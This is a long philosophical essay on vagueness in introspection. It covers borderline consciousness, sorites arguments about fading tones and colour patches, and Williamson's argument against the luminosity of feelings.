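# Vagueness in self-awareness and the indeterminacy of introspective evidence

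## What does it mean to say that someone's awareness is vague?

A person's awareness of something is vague if there are borderline cases in which the person is neither clearly aware of it nor clearly unaware of it. Suppose a listener hears a tone fade through five levels of loudness, from level 5, which she hears plainly, to level 1, which is silence. At each level an experimenter asks, "Do you hear it?" She says yes at level 5 and no at level 1, but around level 3 she hesitates, and neither answer seems right to her.

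Philosophers disagree about how to explain the hesitation. Perhaps there is a fact about whether she hears the tone but she cannot know it, or perhaps there is no determinate fact. The dispute matters because philosophers and psychologists use what people say about their own minds to test claims about consciousness, emotion and perception.

A creature or state is phenomenally conscious when, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that creature or to be in that state. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defines phenomenal consciousness by example, citing the mild pain you notice when you pinch the back of your hand and the visual sensations you notice when you look around. These episodes share an obvious property that is missing, on standard views, from the processes that keep you balanced while you walk. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) follows Ned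 Block in distinguishing phenomenal consciousness from access, which a subject has to a state when its information is available for reasoning, report and the guidance of action. At level 5 the listener has both, since there is something it is like for her to hear the tone and she can also report it. At lower levels she could in principle have one without the other. For example, a very quiet tone might influence her guesses without there being anything it is like for her to hear it.

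Introspection is how a subject forms judgments about her own current mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) requires at least that these judgments be about the mind and not the outside world, about the subject's own mind only, and about what is going on now or a moment ago. Philosophers disagree about whether the process must also be direct, or must detect a state that was already there. "Self-awareness" can mean awareness of oneself as a lasting person, but in the case of the tone it means only awareness of one's own states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) makes the same distinction.

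The listener may answer the experimenter's question without introspecting. Gareth Evans observed that someone who wants to know whether she believes a third world war is coming will think about the world, not about her beliefs. Similarly, someone listening for the tone may decide whether the headphones are making a sound and answer on that basis. Her "no" would then be primarily a judgment about the headphones.

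### Four explanations of the hesitation

The simplest explanation of what happens at level 3 is that the listener either determinately hears the tone or determinately does not, and she is unsure which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" relative to a glance if a glance can't settle the question but his mother can settle it by working out his body mass index. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle it. If the listener is merely unsure, her case is relative, and closer attention might settle it. But closer attention is awkward to apply to an experience, because playing the tone again gives her a new experience rather than a second look at the old one.

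She might instead have an experience that is determinately present but unspecific in what it represents. Schwitzgebel's example is a line of text at the edge of vision. You see that there is text without seeing which words are in it, and it determinately feels like something to see it. Michael Tye, who had once offered the fading tone as a borderline case of consciousness, later came to see it in this second way. Schwitzgebel (2021) reports in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* that Tye changed his mind because one can hear silence. If so, the listener has some auditory experience at every level, and at level 3 its content is something like "maybe a very quiet tone, maybe just silence". Whether people hear silence is disputed. Phillips, in *Hearing and hallucinating silence*, argues that they do, and that we hear pauses, for instance, by hearing the sounds on either side of them.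 He also criticises an earlier defence of heard silence for implying that profoundly deaf people hallucinate silence all the time.

A more radical explanation is that it is indeterminate whether there is any experience. Schwitzgebel calls this borderline consciousness, meaning that it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is something it is like to be in the state. The tone is a slightly misleading example, because the listener is wide awake and may be hearing her own breathing, so there is no need to doubt that she is conscious. But it may be indeterminate whether the tone is part of her experience. Tye's point about silence does not rule this out, because she could determinately be having an auditory experience while it was indeterminate whether that experience was of a tone.

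Shane Wagoner, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, drew a further distinction. Someone may determinately feel a pressure that is a borderline case of pain. Or it may be indeterminate whether their experience has one content or another, in which case there need be no borderline item for them to notice. Wagoner attributed the slide from noise into silence to ignorance, arguing that a person who is unsure whether there is a sound is unsure because of what the experience is like. This is a fair challenge to using the tone as an argument for indeterminacy, but it assumes that there is a determinate fact about what the experience is like at level 3, which is the point at issue.

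Finally, the vagueness may lie in the word "hear". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on vagueness treats "tall" as meaning something like "of a height greater than *t*", where the language leaves the threshold *t* open. "Hear" may similarly require that a sound register strongly enough, without settling how strongly. The experimenter could then replace the word with something more exact, though she would be asking a different question. She could test this explanation against the previous one by asking, "Is there anything it is like for you, as far as the tone goes?" If that produces the same hesitation, the vagueness of "hear" was not the full explanation. The two explanations may still be closely related, because many philosophers think that only words and concepts are vague, not the world itself. On that view, an indeterminate experience is a case that our concept of experience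 fails to settle.

Saying that it is vague whether someone hears a tone is different from saying that hearing comes in degrees. A tone at level 4 is fainter than one at level 5, but the listener may determinately hear both. In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz argue that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. One can agree with them without deciding whether anything is borderline conscious.

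### The sorites paradox

The steps between five levels are large, so suppose instead that the tone falls from level 5 to level 1 in a thousand equal steps, each too small for the listener to notice. This gives a sorites series, a chain of cases that runs from a clear instance of a property to a clear non-instance, with each case barely different from the next. The name comes from the Greek for "heap", and the puzzle is usually attributed to Eubulides, who asked in the fourth century BC how many grains make a heap. For the tone, the puzzle runs as follows.

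1. The listener hears the tone at step 0 (level 5).
2. For every step *n* below 1,000, if she hears the tone at step *n*, she hears it at step *n* + 1.
3. Therefore she hears the tone at step 1,000 (level 1).

Level 1 is silence, so the conclusion is false. But premise 1 is plainly true, premise 2 looks true because no tiny drop in volume seems enough to stop her hearing the tone, and the reasoning is ordinary mathematical induction. The same reasoning, starting from silence and going up, would show that she never hears the tone at all. If we reject premise 2, classical logic commits us to a step at which she hears the tone even though she does not hear it at the very next one.

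Epistemicists hold that vague terms have sharp boundaries whose location nobody can know, so there is a last step at which the listener hears the tone. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, holds that a word's boundaries depend on how speakers use it, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. He adds that knowledge requires a margin for error, meaning that what one knows must also be true in cases one cannot tell apart from one's own. Close to the boundary, a correct "yes" is correct by luck and therefore isn't knowledge. Epistemicism preserves classical logic, but even its defenders grant that it is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) adds the objection that the view seems to need an unknowable function from unknowable patterns of use to unknowable boundaries. Schwitzgebel writes as if indeterminacy were real, but he offers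 epistemicists a translation in which they ask whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like an exact term of physics, and then apply to it whatever they say about the edges of "green".

Supervaluationists hold that a vague term can be made precise in many admissible ways, called sharpenings. One sharpening of "hears the tone" might put the cut-off at step 480, another at step 481. On their view, a sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. "She hears the tone at step 480" may well be neither. "Either she hears it at step 480 or she does not" is true, because it is true on every sharpening. Premise 2 is false, because every sharpening has a cut-off somewhere. It is therefore true that there is a last step at which she hears the tone, although it is not true of any particular step that it is the last. Kit Fine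 and Rosanna Keefe have defended views of this kind. Critics object that a true claim that something exists should have a true instance, and that a true "either/or" sentence should have a true side.

On degree theories, truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1. Suppose that the truth of "she hears the tone" falls evenly from 1 at step 0 to 0 at step 1,000. On a standard rule, due to Jan Łukasiewicz, when the second part of a conditional is less true than the first, the conditional's degree of truth is 1 minus the difference. Each link in the chain, such as "if she hears it at step 500, she hears it at step 501", is then true to degree 0.999. We accept each link because it is so nearly true, but the small losses add up over a thousand steps to a false conclusion. This explains very well why the paradox is tempting. But in the usual versions a conjunction is as true as its less true part, so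 halfway down "she hears it and she does not hear it" is true to degree 0.5, which seems far too high for a contradiction. It is also unclear where the numbers would come from. Dorothy Edgington's version avoids the half-true contradiction by letting degrees of truth combine as probabilities do.

The experimenter's repeated question turns the paradox into what philosophers call a forced march, in which the listener has to give a verdict at every step and sooner or later changes from "yes" to "no". Diana Raffman has suggested why this change may not mark the boundary. When a speaker switches, she also becomes disposed to reclassify some of the steps just before the switch, so that if someone took her back to the last step where she said "yes", she would now say "no". The point at which she switches would then reflect how her dispositions shift along the way as much as what she hears.

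### Determinacy, and what one can know in a borderline case

Philosophers who disagree about all this still need a common way to state the problem, and they can use the operator "determinately". If D*p* stands for "determinately, *p*", then it is borderline whether *p* just when neither D*p* nor D(not-*p*). So if it is borderline whether she hears the tone, it is also borderline whether she fails to hear it. For a supervaluationist, D*p* means that *p* is true on every sharpening; for a degree theorist, that *p* is true to degree 1; and for an epistemicist, roughly, that *p* is true and not too close to an unknowable boundary. The position of the operator matters. "She does not determinately hear it" is much weaker than "she determinately does not hear it", and "she determinately feels something borderline painful" can differ from "it is borderline whether she feels pain", which is Wagoner's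 distinction.

Suppose that levels 5 and 1 are clear cases and level 3 is borderline. It may be unclear whether she determinately hears the tone at level 4 or whether that level is already borderline. Vagueness about which cases are borderline is called higher-order vagueness. It is a problem for any theory that puts a middle category between true and false, because the boundary of that category needs explaining too. An experimenter who added "borderline" to the listener's permitted answers would likewise replace one unclear boundary with two. Not everyone accepts higher-order vagueness. Crispin Wright denies that there are any definite borderline cases, and Raffman has evidence that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange.

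The usual view is that if it is borderline whether something is so, nobody is in a position to know that it is so. This principle may be called Preclusion. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, calls a closely related principle "Unknowability" and remarks that almost everyone who has written on the topic has found it obvious. Ordinary concessions support Preclusion, since someone who admits that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" has admitted to not knowing that it is seaworthy.

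The classical motivation is more theoretical. Someone could have every measurement of the tone and of the listener's ears and brain, and still not be willing to say whether the listener hears the tone at level 3. This person knows neither that she hears it at that level nor that she doesn't. By classical logic one of the two is true, so the person is missing a truth that more measurements would not supply. Preclusion explains this ignorance, since the borderline status itself prevents knowledge.

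Dorr thinks that "ignorance" is the wrong word for such cases. Suppose you can see a glass just well enough to know that it is between 60 and 70 per cent full. If someone asks whether it is at least 65 per cent full, "I don't know" is the right reply. If they ask whether it is "pretty full", the same reply is misleading, because it suggests that you cannot see the glass very well. "Sort of" would be better. On Dorr's account, you avoid a plain yes or no because either would give a false impression, not because you are missing a fact. He shows, using fairly uncontroversial logic, that this account and Preclusion cannot both be true if there is any indeterminacy, and he is not the only philosopher to have challenged Preclusion. Similarly, a listener who says "I don't know" about the tone at level 3 may seem not to have been paying attention, when in fact she was and "sort of" would have been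 accurate.

Preclusion is easy to accept about heaps or ferries, but harder to accept about one's own experience. Many philosophers have thought that how one's experience seems and how it is cannot differ, and some have thought that one is always in a position to know what one is feeling. But if it is borderline whether the listener hears the tone, Preclusion implies that she is not in a position to know whether she does, however carefully she attends.

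She will usually answer anyway, particularly if the experimenter accepts only "yes" or "no". *Introspection* (Sackur 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the common scientific practice of using such answers as data without taking them at face value. This is straightforward as long as there is a fact that makes the answer right or wrong, because the experimenter can then ask how reliable the listener is. At level 3 there may be no such fact. Her "yes" might still be evidence that the headphones were producing a sound, or that she is quick to say yes, but the experimenter wanted to learn about her experience. If it is indeterminate what a subject is aware of, what is the subject's report evidence for?

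## Can neighbouring experiences all seem the same while the first and last differ?

The sorites argument about the fading tone assumed that no tiny drop in volume could stop the listener hearing it. One can reject that assumption, if reluctantly, because even a tiny drop changes the volume. The corresponding assumption is harder to reject in a sorites argument about appearances. Suppose there are thirty colour patches in a row. Each looks exactly the same colour as the next, but the first looks red and the last looks orange. If two patches look the same colour and one of them looks red, then surely the other looks red too. After twenty-nine applications of this principle, it follows that the last patch, which looks orange, also looks red.

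Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, points out that this argument does not depend on "red" tolerating small changes in appearance, because neighbouring patches look the same. It does depend on the row being possible, which it is only if the relation "looks the same as" is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it links *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it also links *a* to *c*. For example, "taller than" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not.

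However long the row is, if neighbouring patches all look the same but the first and last look different, it contains three patches related in the same way. If we compare each patch in order with patch 1, and patch 9 is the first that looks different, then patch 1 looks the same as patch 8, and patch 8 looks the same as patch 9, but patch 1 does not look the same as patch 9. Many people find the long row obviously possible, but Speaks (2009), in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua*, observes that it is much less obvious that three experiences could be related like this.

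### Dummett and Wright on "red"

Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, used such rows to argue that part of our language is incoherent. His target was observational predicates, which we can apply to a thing just by observing it, for example by looking or listening. Suppose I call one patch red and can see no difference in colour between it and a second patch. If looking is enough to tell me what is red, I have to call the second patch red too. But no predicate can obey this rule consistently along a row that runs from red to blue, because someone who applies the rule at every step will end up calling a plainly blue patch red. Dummett concluded that using such predicates is "intrinsically incoherent", and that we avoid contradiction in practice because nobody applies the rule enough times.

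Earlier in the same paper he tried treating "red" as a word with many admissible sharpenings, as supervaluationists do. He gave this up because it treats vagueness as something we haven't bothered to remove. Any sharp cut-off would fall between two shades that look alike, so nobody could tell by looking which was red, and "red" would no longer be an observational word.

Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, called a predicate tolerant if some amount of change is always too small to affect whether it applies. He gave two reasons for thinking that colour words are tolerant. First, we learn them from samples and use them without carrying a colour chart, so a change too slight to remember cannot turn something red into something that isn't. Second, we apply them by looking, so if a colour word applies to one of two patches that look the same, it must apply to the other.

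One objection is that we may have no instruction about where to stop applying "red", which is different from having an instruction never to stop. Two countries can agree that there is a border between them without agreeing where it runs. Wright replied that our need to remember colours and recognise them by eye rules out a line between two matching patches, because such a line would defeat the purpose of the word. He did not think that degrees of redness would help. A speaker can only apply the word to a patch or withhold it, and "on balance, it is right to call this red" seems to be as tolerant as "this is red".

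Dummett accepted the inconsistency and concluded that there are no phenomenal qualities of the kind philosophers had traditionally believed in. Wright instead blamed the assumption that speakers follow rules which they can discover by reflecting on their own practice. He noted that people use colour words informatively and mostly consistently, which they could hardly do by following contradictory rules. In a later essay, also called *‘Wang’s Paradox’* (2007), he argued that competent use of "looks red" is, in a certain sense, unprincipled. That may resolve the puzzle about the word, but the three patches would be just as puzzling to a creature that had no colour words.

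### A subject with a threshold of three units

Suppose colour patches are numbered from 0 to 30, each one unit of hue further from red than the one before, and a subject can tell two patches apart only when they differ by at least 3 units.

| Patches | Difference in units | Can she tell them apart directly? | A third patch that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | No | 3, which she can tell from 0 but not from 1 |
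| 0 and 2 | 2 | No | 4, which she can tell from 0 but not from 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | No | 0, which she can tell from 4 but not from 2 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | Yes | None needed |

She cannot tell patch 0 from patch 2, or patch 2 from patch 4, but she can tell patch 0 from patch 4. Her inability to tell patches apart is therefore non-transitive, but this is neither paradoxical nor even vague. "She cannot tell it from patch 0" is true of patches 0, 1 and 2 and false of all the others. Dummett made the same point with a minute hand that jumps 6 minutes of arc every second, watched by someone who can detect only movements of 24 minutes or more. She cannot see that the hand has moved until four seconds have passed. He found predicates like "red" incoherent, but not relational expressions of this sort.

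The last column of the table applies Nelson Goodman's proposal that two shades are identical only if they match all the same shades. By this test, no two patches in the set have the same shade, even though the subject cannot see any difference between some of them, such as patches 0 and 1.

Dummett objected that Goodman's test separates too many shades. Suppose a second subject needs a difference of 10 units to tell two patches apart. She can pick out at most four patches that all look different (0, 10, 20 and 30), while the first subject can pick out eleven. Both see thirty-one shades by Goodman's test. The number depends on how many patches the experimenter made and hardly at all on the subject's eyes, which is strange for a theory of how things look. Wright added that nothing could count as finding out that two patches have the same Goodman shade, since a further patch might always separate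 them. He also thought that the third patch has to be physically present. If the subject remembers patch 0 only as looking just like patch 2, then even with a perfect memory she cannot tell whether patch 3, which she is now looking at, would have matched patch 0.

The comparison with patch 3 shows that patches 0 and 1 differ and affect her differently. To conclude that they also looked different to her when she saw them side by side and said "same", one has to assume that patch 1 looked the same next to patch 0 as it later did next to patch 3.

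### Whether a patch keeps its look

Graff, following Frank Jackson, thinks we are often not entitled to assume that the middle patch looks the same in both comparisons. Michael may be taller than Graham in 1990, Graham taller than Dan in 1985, and Dan taller than Michael in 1995. Nobody would conclude from this that "taller than" is not transitive, because people grow. If the subject sees the pairs one after another, the look of the middle patch may change too.

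Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, list Raffman among the few philosophers who have resisted non-transitivity. She treats discriminability as relative to a context of comparison. This fits her account of the forced march, on which a speaker's dispositions shift during the march. Someone walking along the colour patches could say "same" at every pair while her impression of the patches she had already passed shifted as she moved. There would then be no single moment at which all the neighbours matched and the ends differed. This seems a good account of patches seen in succession. It is less clearly a good account of seeing the whole row at once, though even then the subject has to move her attention from pair to pair.

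Benj Hellie argued in *Noise and perceptual indiscriminability* (2005) that perception represents colours inexactly because it is noisy, and that we can notice this noise in the experience itself, for instance as a kind of flickering. Whether transitivity fails then depends on what "indiscriminable" means. Suppose that in the three-unit case, patch 10 produces a response of 9 on one occasion and 11 on another. If two patches match when they produce exactly the same response on a given occasion, matching is transitive, because two numbers that are each equal to a third are equal to each other. If they match when the subject cannot reliably tell them apart, matching is not transitive, and her threshold of 3 units describes how often she gets the answer right.

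Visual noise also weakens the third-patch test. In *Triangulating How Things Look*, Morrison (2015) considers the view that two patches we cannot tell apart may still look different to us, and that further comparisons can reveal this. He argues that noise prevents this view from solving the puzzle. In the example, the subject's response to patch 1 may have changed between the two comparisons, so the second comparison is weak evidence about how the patches looked during the first.

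In *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, Papineau doubts that telling two patches apart requires a different colour response to each. He argues that people have only a limited range of colour responses to surfaces seen singly, plus a separate ability to register that two adjacent surfaces differ. If he is right, the subject could see that patches 0 and 4 differ while having the same colour response to both.

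### Differences that nobody notices

Graff, who later took the name Delia Graff Fara, developed her thesis chapter into *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001), which argues that "looks the same as" is transitive. She argues partly from the truism that gives rise to the paradox, that if two patches look the same, both look red if either does. If non-transitivity forces us to deny this, she would rather give up non-transitivity.

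Chuard and Corry reply that a non-transitive trio is compatible with the truism, because all three patches may look red. This is correct but of limited help to them, because if we replace "looks red" with "looks the same as patch 1", the truism more or less amounts to the claim that looking the same is transitive. They concede in a footnote that their point may not hold for predicates this precise.

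In the thesis, Graff also imagines an observer who cannot distinguish the positions of two clock hands unless they are more than 90 degrees apart. The clock has a translucent red hand at twelve, a yellow one at two and a blue one at four. The yellow hand looks to her to be where the red one is, so she should see a single orange hand there. It also looks to be where the blue one is, so she should see a green hand there. The yellow hand would then appear to be in two places at once. Graff concludes that no such observer could exist, and that we are not versions of her who can distinguish smaller differences. The argument assumes that if she cannot distinguish the positions of two hands, they look to her to be in exactly the same place. If experience represents positions inexactly, as Hellie thinks it represents colours, the yellow hand might look to be roughly where each of the others is without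 appearing twice.

The main obstacle for Graff Fara is Wright's proof, which starts from the experience of smooth change. Wright considers a band that seems to shade smoothly from red to orange, and assumes that we can distinguish only finitely many colours on it. He selects as many points as possible that all look different from one another, then considers two neighbouring points in this selection. Every point between them must match at least one of the two, or it could have been added to the selection. If matching were transitive, no point could match both, since the two would then match each other. The stretch between them would therefore divide into a block that matches the left-hand point and a block that matches the right-hand one, with a visible jump where the blocks meet. But the band looks smooth, so matching is not transitive.

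Graff Fara accepts that finite powers of discrimination, transitivity and perfectly smooth appearances cannot all hold together, and is willing to give up the smooth appearances. She suggests that a colour spectrum might really look like a million very narrow stripes, each slightly different from the next, and still strike us as smooth. De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual indiscriminability*, reply that she has misunderstood what Wright meant by a phenomenal continuum. They argue that the existence of such continua, in Wright's sense, follows from our finite powers of discrimination, given a plausible assumption about the physical world.

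Her suggestion about the stripes depends on distinguishing how something looks from what we notice about how it looks. If we watch the hour hand of a clock for twenty seconds, it seems to stand still. It may look to be in the same place at the end as at the start, or it may look to be in a slightly different place without our noticing. She supports the second possibility with the case of a friend who has lightened her hair and asks, "Do I look different?" You can't find a difference until she tells you, and then you see it. It seems wrong to say that her hair began to look different only when she told you.

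Chuard and Corry accept the description of the hair but not the comparison with the clock. You could have noticed the hair, and you do once you know where to look, but nobody can notice the hour hand's movement over twenty seconds, however hard they stare. Chuard and Corry propose that something looks a certain way to a person only if that person could notice that it does. If so, the hour hand does not look to move in the first twenty seconds or in the next twenty. If people can notice a change over the full forty, as Chuard and Corry assume for the sake of argument, then "looks to be in the same position as" is not transitive.

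Graff Fara has a further argument about clocks. In twenty seconds the hour hand turns through a sixth of a degree, which the second hand covers in a thirty-sixth of a second. If a change of that size never looks like a change, the second hand ought to look still during every thirty-sixth of a second, yet it looks to be moving the whole time. Phillips, in *Indiscriminability and experience of change*, answers that there is a conflict here only if we think of the experience of motion as a rapid series of still pictures. If experiencing motion at all takes longer than a thirty-sixth of a second, the second hand need not look still during any of these intervals.

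The answer therefore depends largely on Chuard and Corry's principle that what we cannot notice is not part of how things look, which they describe as the default view and do not try to prove. Deutsch (2005), in *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, is willing to accept an unwelcome consequence of this principle. He concludes from rows of colour patches that having the same phenomenal character is not a transitive relation. But identity is transitive, so two experiences with "the same character" could not simply be two experiences that share one overall character. Rejecting the principle is also difficult, because the subject who looks carefully at patches 0 and 2 and says that they look the same may then be wrong about her own experience, and looking longer at the two of them would not correct her. Fantl and Howell (2003), in *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens*, discuss a "weak realism"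 that accepts this consequence, on which phenomenal states exist but we cannot always make justified judgments about all of their properties.

Threshold experiments alone cannot settle the question, because both sides agree about which patches the subject can tell apart. They disagree about whether her answering "same" means that her experiences are the same too. If Graff Fara is right, they may not be, and introspection can miss a difference that is determinately there. That would be ordinary ignorance of one's own mind, which Williamson's margin for error would also lead one to expect, and it would not require the experience to be indeterminate.

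## Can one always know what one is feeling?

In chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that people sometimes have a feeling without being able to know that they have it. In his example, a person attends to her feeling as closely as she can, but for part of the morning she feels cold and cannot know that she does. His claim is not about repressed feelings or feelings that people are too busy to notice.

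The argument targets luminosity. A condition is luminous if, whenever one is in it, one is in a position to know that one is in it. One is in a position to know something if no obstacle prevents one from knowing it, so that one would know the answer if one did what one could to settle the question. Having hands is not luminous, because someone blind and paralysed might have hands and be unable to find out. But feeling cold and being in pain have seemed luminous to many philosophers, and Descartes thought it self-evident that the mind must be aware of everything in it. If feeling cold and not feeling cold are both luminous, then feeling cold is transparent, which means that one can always tell whether one feels cold.

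### The cold morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing cold and feels hot by noon. She warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. She spends the whole morning considering whether she feels cold, so if she is ever in a position to know that she does, she knows it. We can number the milliseconds from 0 at dawn to *n* at noon and consider four claims.

1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at millisecond *i*, she knows at *i* that she feels cold.
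2. Margin: if she knows at millisecond *i* that she feels cold, she feels cold at *i* + 1.
3. She feels cold at millisecond 0.
4. She does not feel cold at millisecond *n*.

She feels cold at 0, so by claim 1 she knows it, and by claim 2 she feels cold at 1. By claim 1 she knows that too, so by claim 2 she feels cold at 2. After *n* rounds, she feels cold at noon, which contradicts claim 4. Claims 3 and 4 are stipulated in the example, so either luminosity or the margin premise must be false, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

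One might doubt that anyone can decide what she is feeling in a millisecond. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker replies on Williamson's behalf that we can spread the same number of cases over a longer period and let the feeling change in tiny jumps, with a pause after each.

The margin premise is the controversial one. Williamson defends it by arguing that knowledge must be reliable. Suppose she knows at *i* that she feels cold, and is therefore fairly confident of it. A millisecond later she is almost as confident, on almost the same basis. If she no longer feels cold by then, her confidence is misplaced, and Williamson thinks her nearly identical confidence at *i* was too close to error to count as knowledge.

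Similar examples are easy to construct for other conditions. A pain can subside until it is gone, or two words that a speaker uses as synonyms can slowly come to differ in meaning. Williamson concludes that hardly anything about our own minds is luminous, and he relies on this later in the book when he argues that a person's evidence is what she knows.

### A model with a margin of two

Suppose we could measure how warm she feels on a scale from 0 (freezing) to 100 (hot), and that she feels cold if and only if her level is 50 or below. Suppose also that she knows something about her feeling if and only if it is true at every level within 2 of her own. She must then be at 48 or below to know that she feels cold. At 49 she feels cold but does not know it, because 51 is within 2 of 49 and she would not feel cold at 51. Likewise, she must be above 52 to know that she does not feel cold.

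| Felt warmth | Does she feel cold? | Does she know the answer? | Does she know that she knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 47 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 49 | Yes | No | No |
| 51 | No | No | No |
| 53 | No | Yes | No |
| 55 | No | Yes | Yes |

To know that she knows that she feels cold, she must be at 46 or below, so that she would still know she feels cold if she felt 2 units warmer. Each further layer of knowledge lowers the limit by another 2 units. At 0, the coldest possible feeling, she can have at most twenty-five layers.

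If dawn is at six o'clock and she warms at a steady rate, she stops feeling cold at nine, and a change of 2 units takes a little over seven minutes. So from just before 8.53 until nine she feels cold and cannot know it. Nor can she know, during that time, that she doesn't know it. At 49, for example, she does not know that she feels cold, but she cannot know this because 47 is within her margin, and at 47 she does know that she feels cold.

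The model assumes the margin, so it gives no reason to believe in one. It does show that claims 2, 3 and 4 are consistent, and that a person who lacks luminosity need not be badly out of touch with her feelings. For all but about fourteen minutes of a six-hour morning, this woman knows whether she feels cold.

Williamson also argues against the KK principle, which says that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. In his example, Mr Magoo looks out of his window at a tree that is 666 inches tall. He knows that he cannot judge heights to the inch, so he knows that if the tree were 2 inches tall, he would not know that it wasn't 1 inch tall. But he does know that it isn't 1 inch tall, and by the KK principle he knows that he knows this, so he can deduce that it isn't 2 inches tall either. After 665 such deductions he "knows" that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which is false. Someone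 could keep the KK principle by denying that knowledge always survives so long a chain of deductions. But even some critics of the cold morning argument accept Williamson's conclusion about KK. Weatherson (2004), for example, agrees in *Luminous Margins* that a person can know where to buy the best Guinness without knowing that he knows it.

### Is it a sorites argument?

Like the argument about the fading tone, the reasoning about the cold morning moves in tiny steps from a truth to a falsehood. Williamson replies that the two have different premises. A sorites argument would need the premise that if she feels cold at *i*, she feels cold at *i* + 1, which leads to absurdity by itself. The margin premise is that if she knows at *i* that she feels cold, she feels cold at *i* + 1. Applying it again requires luminosity to get from her feeling cold to her knowing that she does. Weatherson grants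 this but observes that there may be no reason to accept a premise even if it isn't paradoxical.

A better test is to make the words precise. "One grain can't turn a non-heap into a heap" becomes plainly false once we fix the number of grains that makes a heap. In the model, "feels cold" means 50 or below, yet this precision doesn't make the margin premise any less plausible. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, calls a case like 50 "liminal", meaning that it is a case of feeling cold but an extremely similar case is not. She avoids the word "borderline" because people associate it with vagueness, and even a precise condition can have liminal cases. If Williamson is right, the woman's ignorance at 49 does not come from vagueness in "cold".

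The margin premise still has to be derived from reliability. Reliability is usually expressed as a safety condition, which says that one knows something only if it is true in all similar cases in which one believes it. This rules out false beliefs in similar cases but, as Berker points out, it does not rule out similar cases in which the thing is false and one has stopped believing it. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold. Then she never has a false belief, and safety gives no reason to deny that she knew she felt cold until the feeling stopped. We could add that if she believes at *i* that she feels cold, she believes it at *i* + 1, but this is a sorites premise, with "believes" as its vague word.

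Srinivasan replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that the woman could easily have gone on believing that she feels cold, even if she does not. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it contains a lot of marbles will be disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999, even if on some occasion she does not. Beliefs about feelings presumably work the same way. So there is a possible morning, very like the actual one, on which the woman feels exactly as she actually does at *i* + 1 and still believes that she feels cold. If she has stopped feeling cold by *i* + 1, this possible belief is false, and it is close enough to her actual belief at *i* to stop that belief from being knowledge.

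Berker had objected that a premise of this kind, applied often enough, leads to a possible person who feels as if she were at the centre of the sun and believes that she feels cold. He doubts that such a person could exist. Srinivasan replies that similarity weakens over many steps, so this person would be nothing like the woman in the story, and she finds it easy enough to imagine prolonged psychological priming leaving someone that confused. Her answer to the original difficulty requires only that a small mistake be a nearby possibility, not that the extreme case be one, and it is hard to deny that a small mistake is nearby for a creature with ordinary dispositions.

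All this assumes that when the woman stops feeling cold, it becomes false that she feels cold. If there are borderline cases, it might first become neither true nor false. Suppose she is at the last moment when it is true that she feels cold. Vogel, whom Srinivasan discusses, thinks that a nearby belief that is neither true nor false does not prevent her from knowing that she feels cold. Vogel compares her to a baseball umpire who gets every clear pitch right but occasionally calls "ball" on a pitch too close to call even on replay, and thinks the umpire still knows in the clear cases. Srinivasan disagrees, because a pitcher hurt by one of these close calls may rightly complain that the umpire was mistaken, since the pitch was not a ball.

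She also uses another of Vogel's examples, in which an urn contains some perfectly red chips and some borderline red ones. Before seeing the chip someone is about to draw, you believe it will be red. Even if it turns out to be perfectly red, you did not know it would be red. This seems right, but you were guessing about a chip you had not seen. The umpire, by contrast, looks at each pitch as it comes, much as the woman attends to each feeling, and intuitions about the umpire are less firm.

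### If the belief depends on the feeling

Few people would object to Williamson's argument if it were about the temperature outdoors. Someone judging the temperature by feel could easily have gone on believing for a moment too long that it was below some figure. Berker says that defenders of luminosity do not think we know our feelings this way, through an inner eye that might be slightly slow. They may hold that once the woman has considered the question as carefully as possible, she cannot believe that she feels cold unless she does. If so, there is no possible morning on which she goes on believing it for a moment too long.

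Berker argues that Williamson begs the question if he assumes that there is no such connection, since a close tie between feelings and beliefs about them is usually why people think feelings are luminous. He does not try to prove that there is such a connection, but he says there must be some connection. He does not think a person's beliefs about his experiences could be consistently and wildly wrong, so that he believed, for instance, that he had a splitting headache when nothing hurt and that he was seeing black coal when he was having an experience as of a snowball. But a person might be unable to make errors like these and still be wrong by a few milliseconds.

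Weatherson describes how feeling cold and believing that one feels cold might be more closely connected. In his version of the story, the brain state that makes Mr Davis feel cold is also his belief that he feels cold. The belief ends when the feeling does, so it can never be false.

Weatherson explains why Mr Davis's belief that he feels cold could be knowledge by distinguishing the safety of a belief from the safety of its content. Suppose Mr Davis guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. The content of his guess is true in every possible case, but a lucky guess is not knowledge. Weatherson's explanation is that the same belief could easily have been false, because the brain state that holds it could easily have held a wrong answer, such as 338. On this account, Mr Davis's belief that he feels cold could not have been false, even though he will not feel cold a millisecond later.

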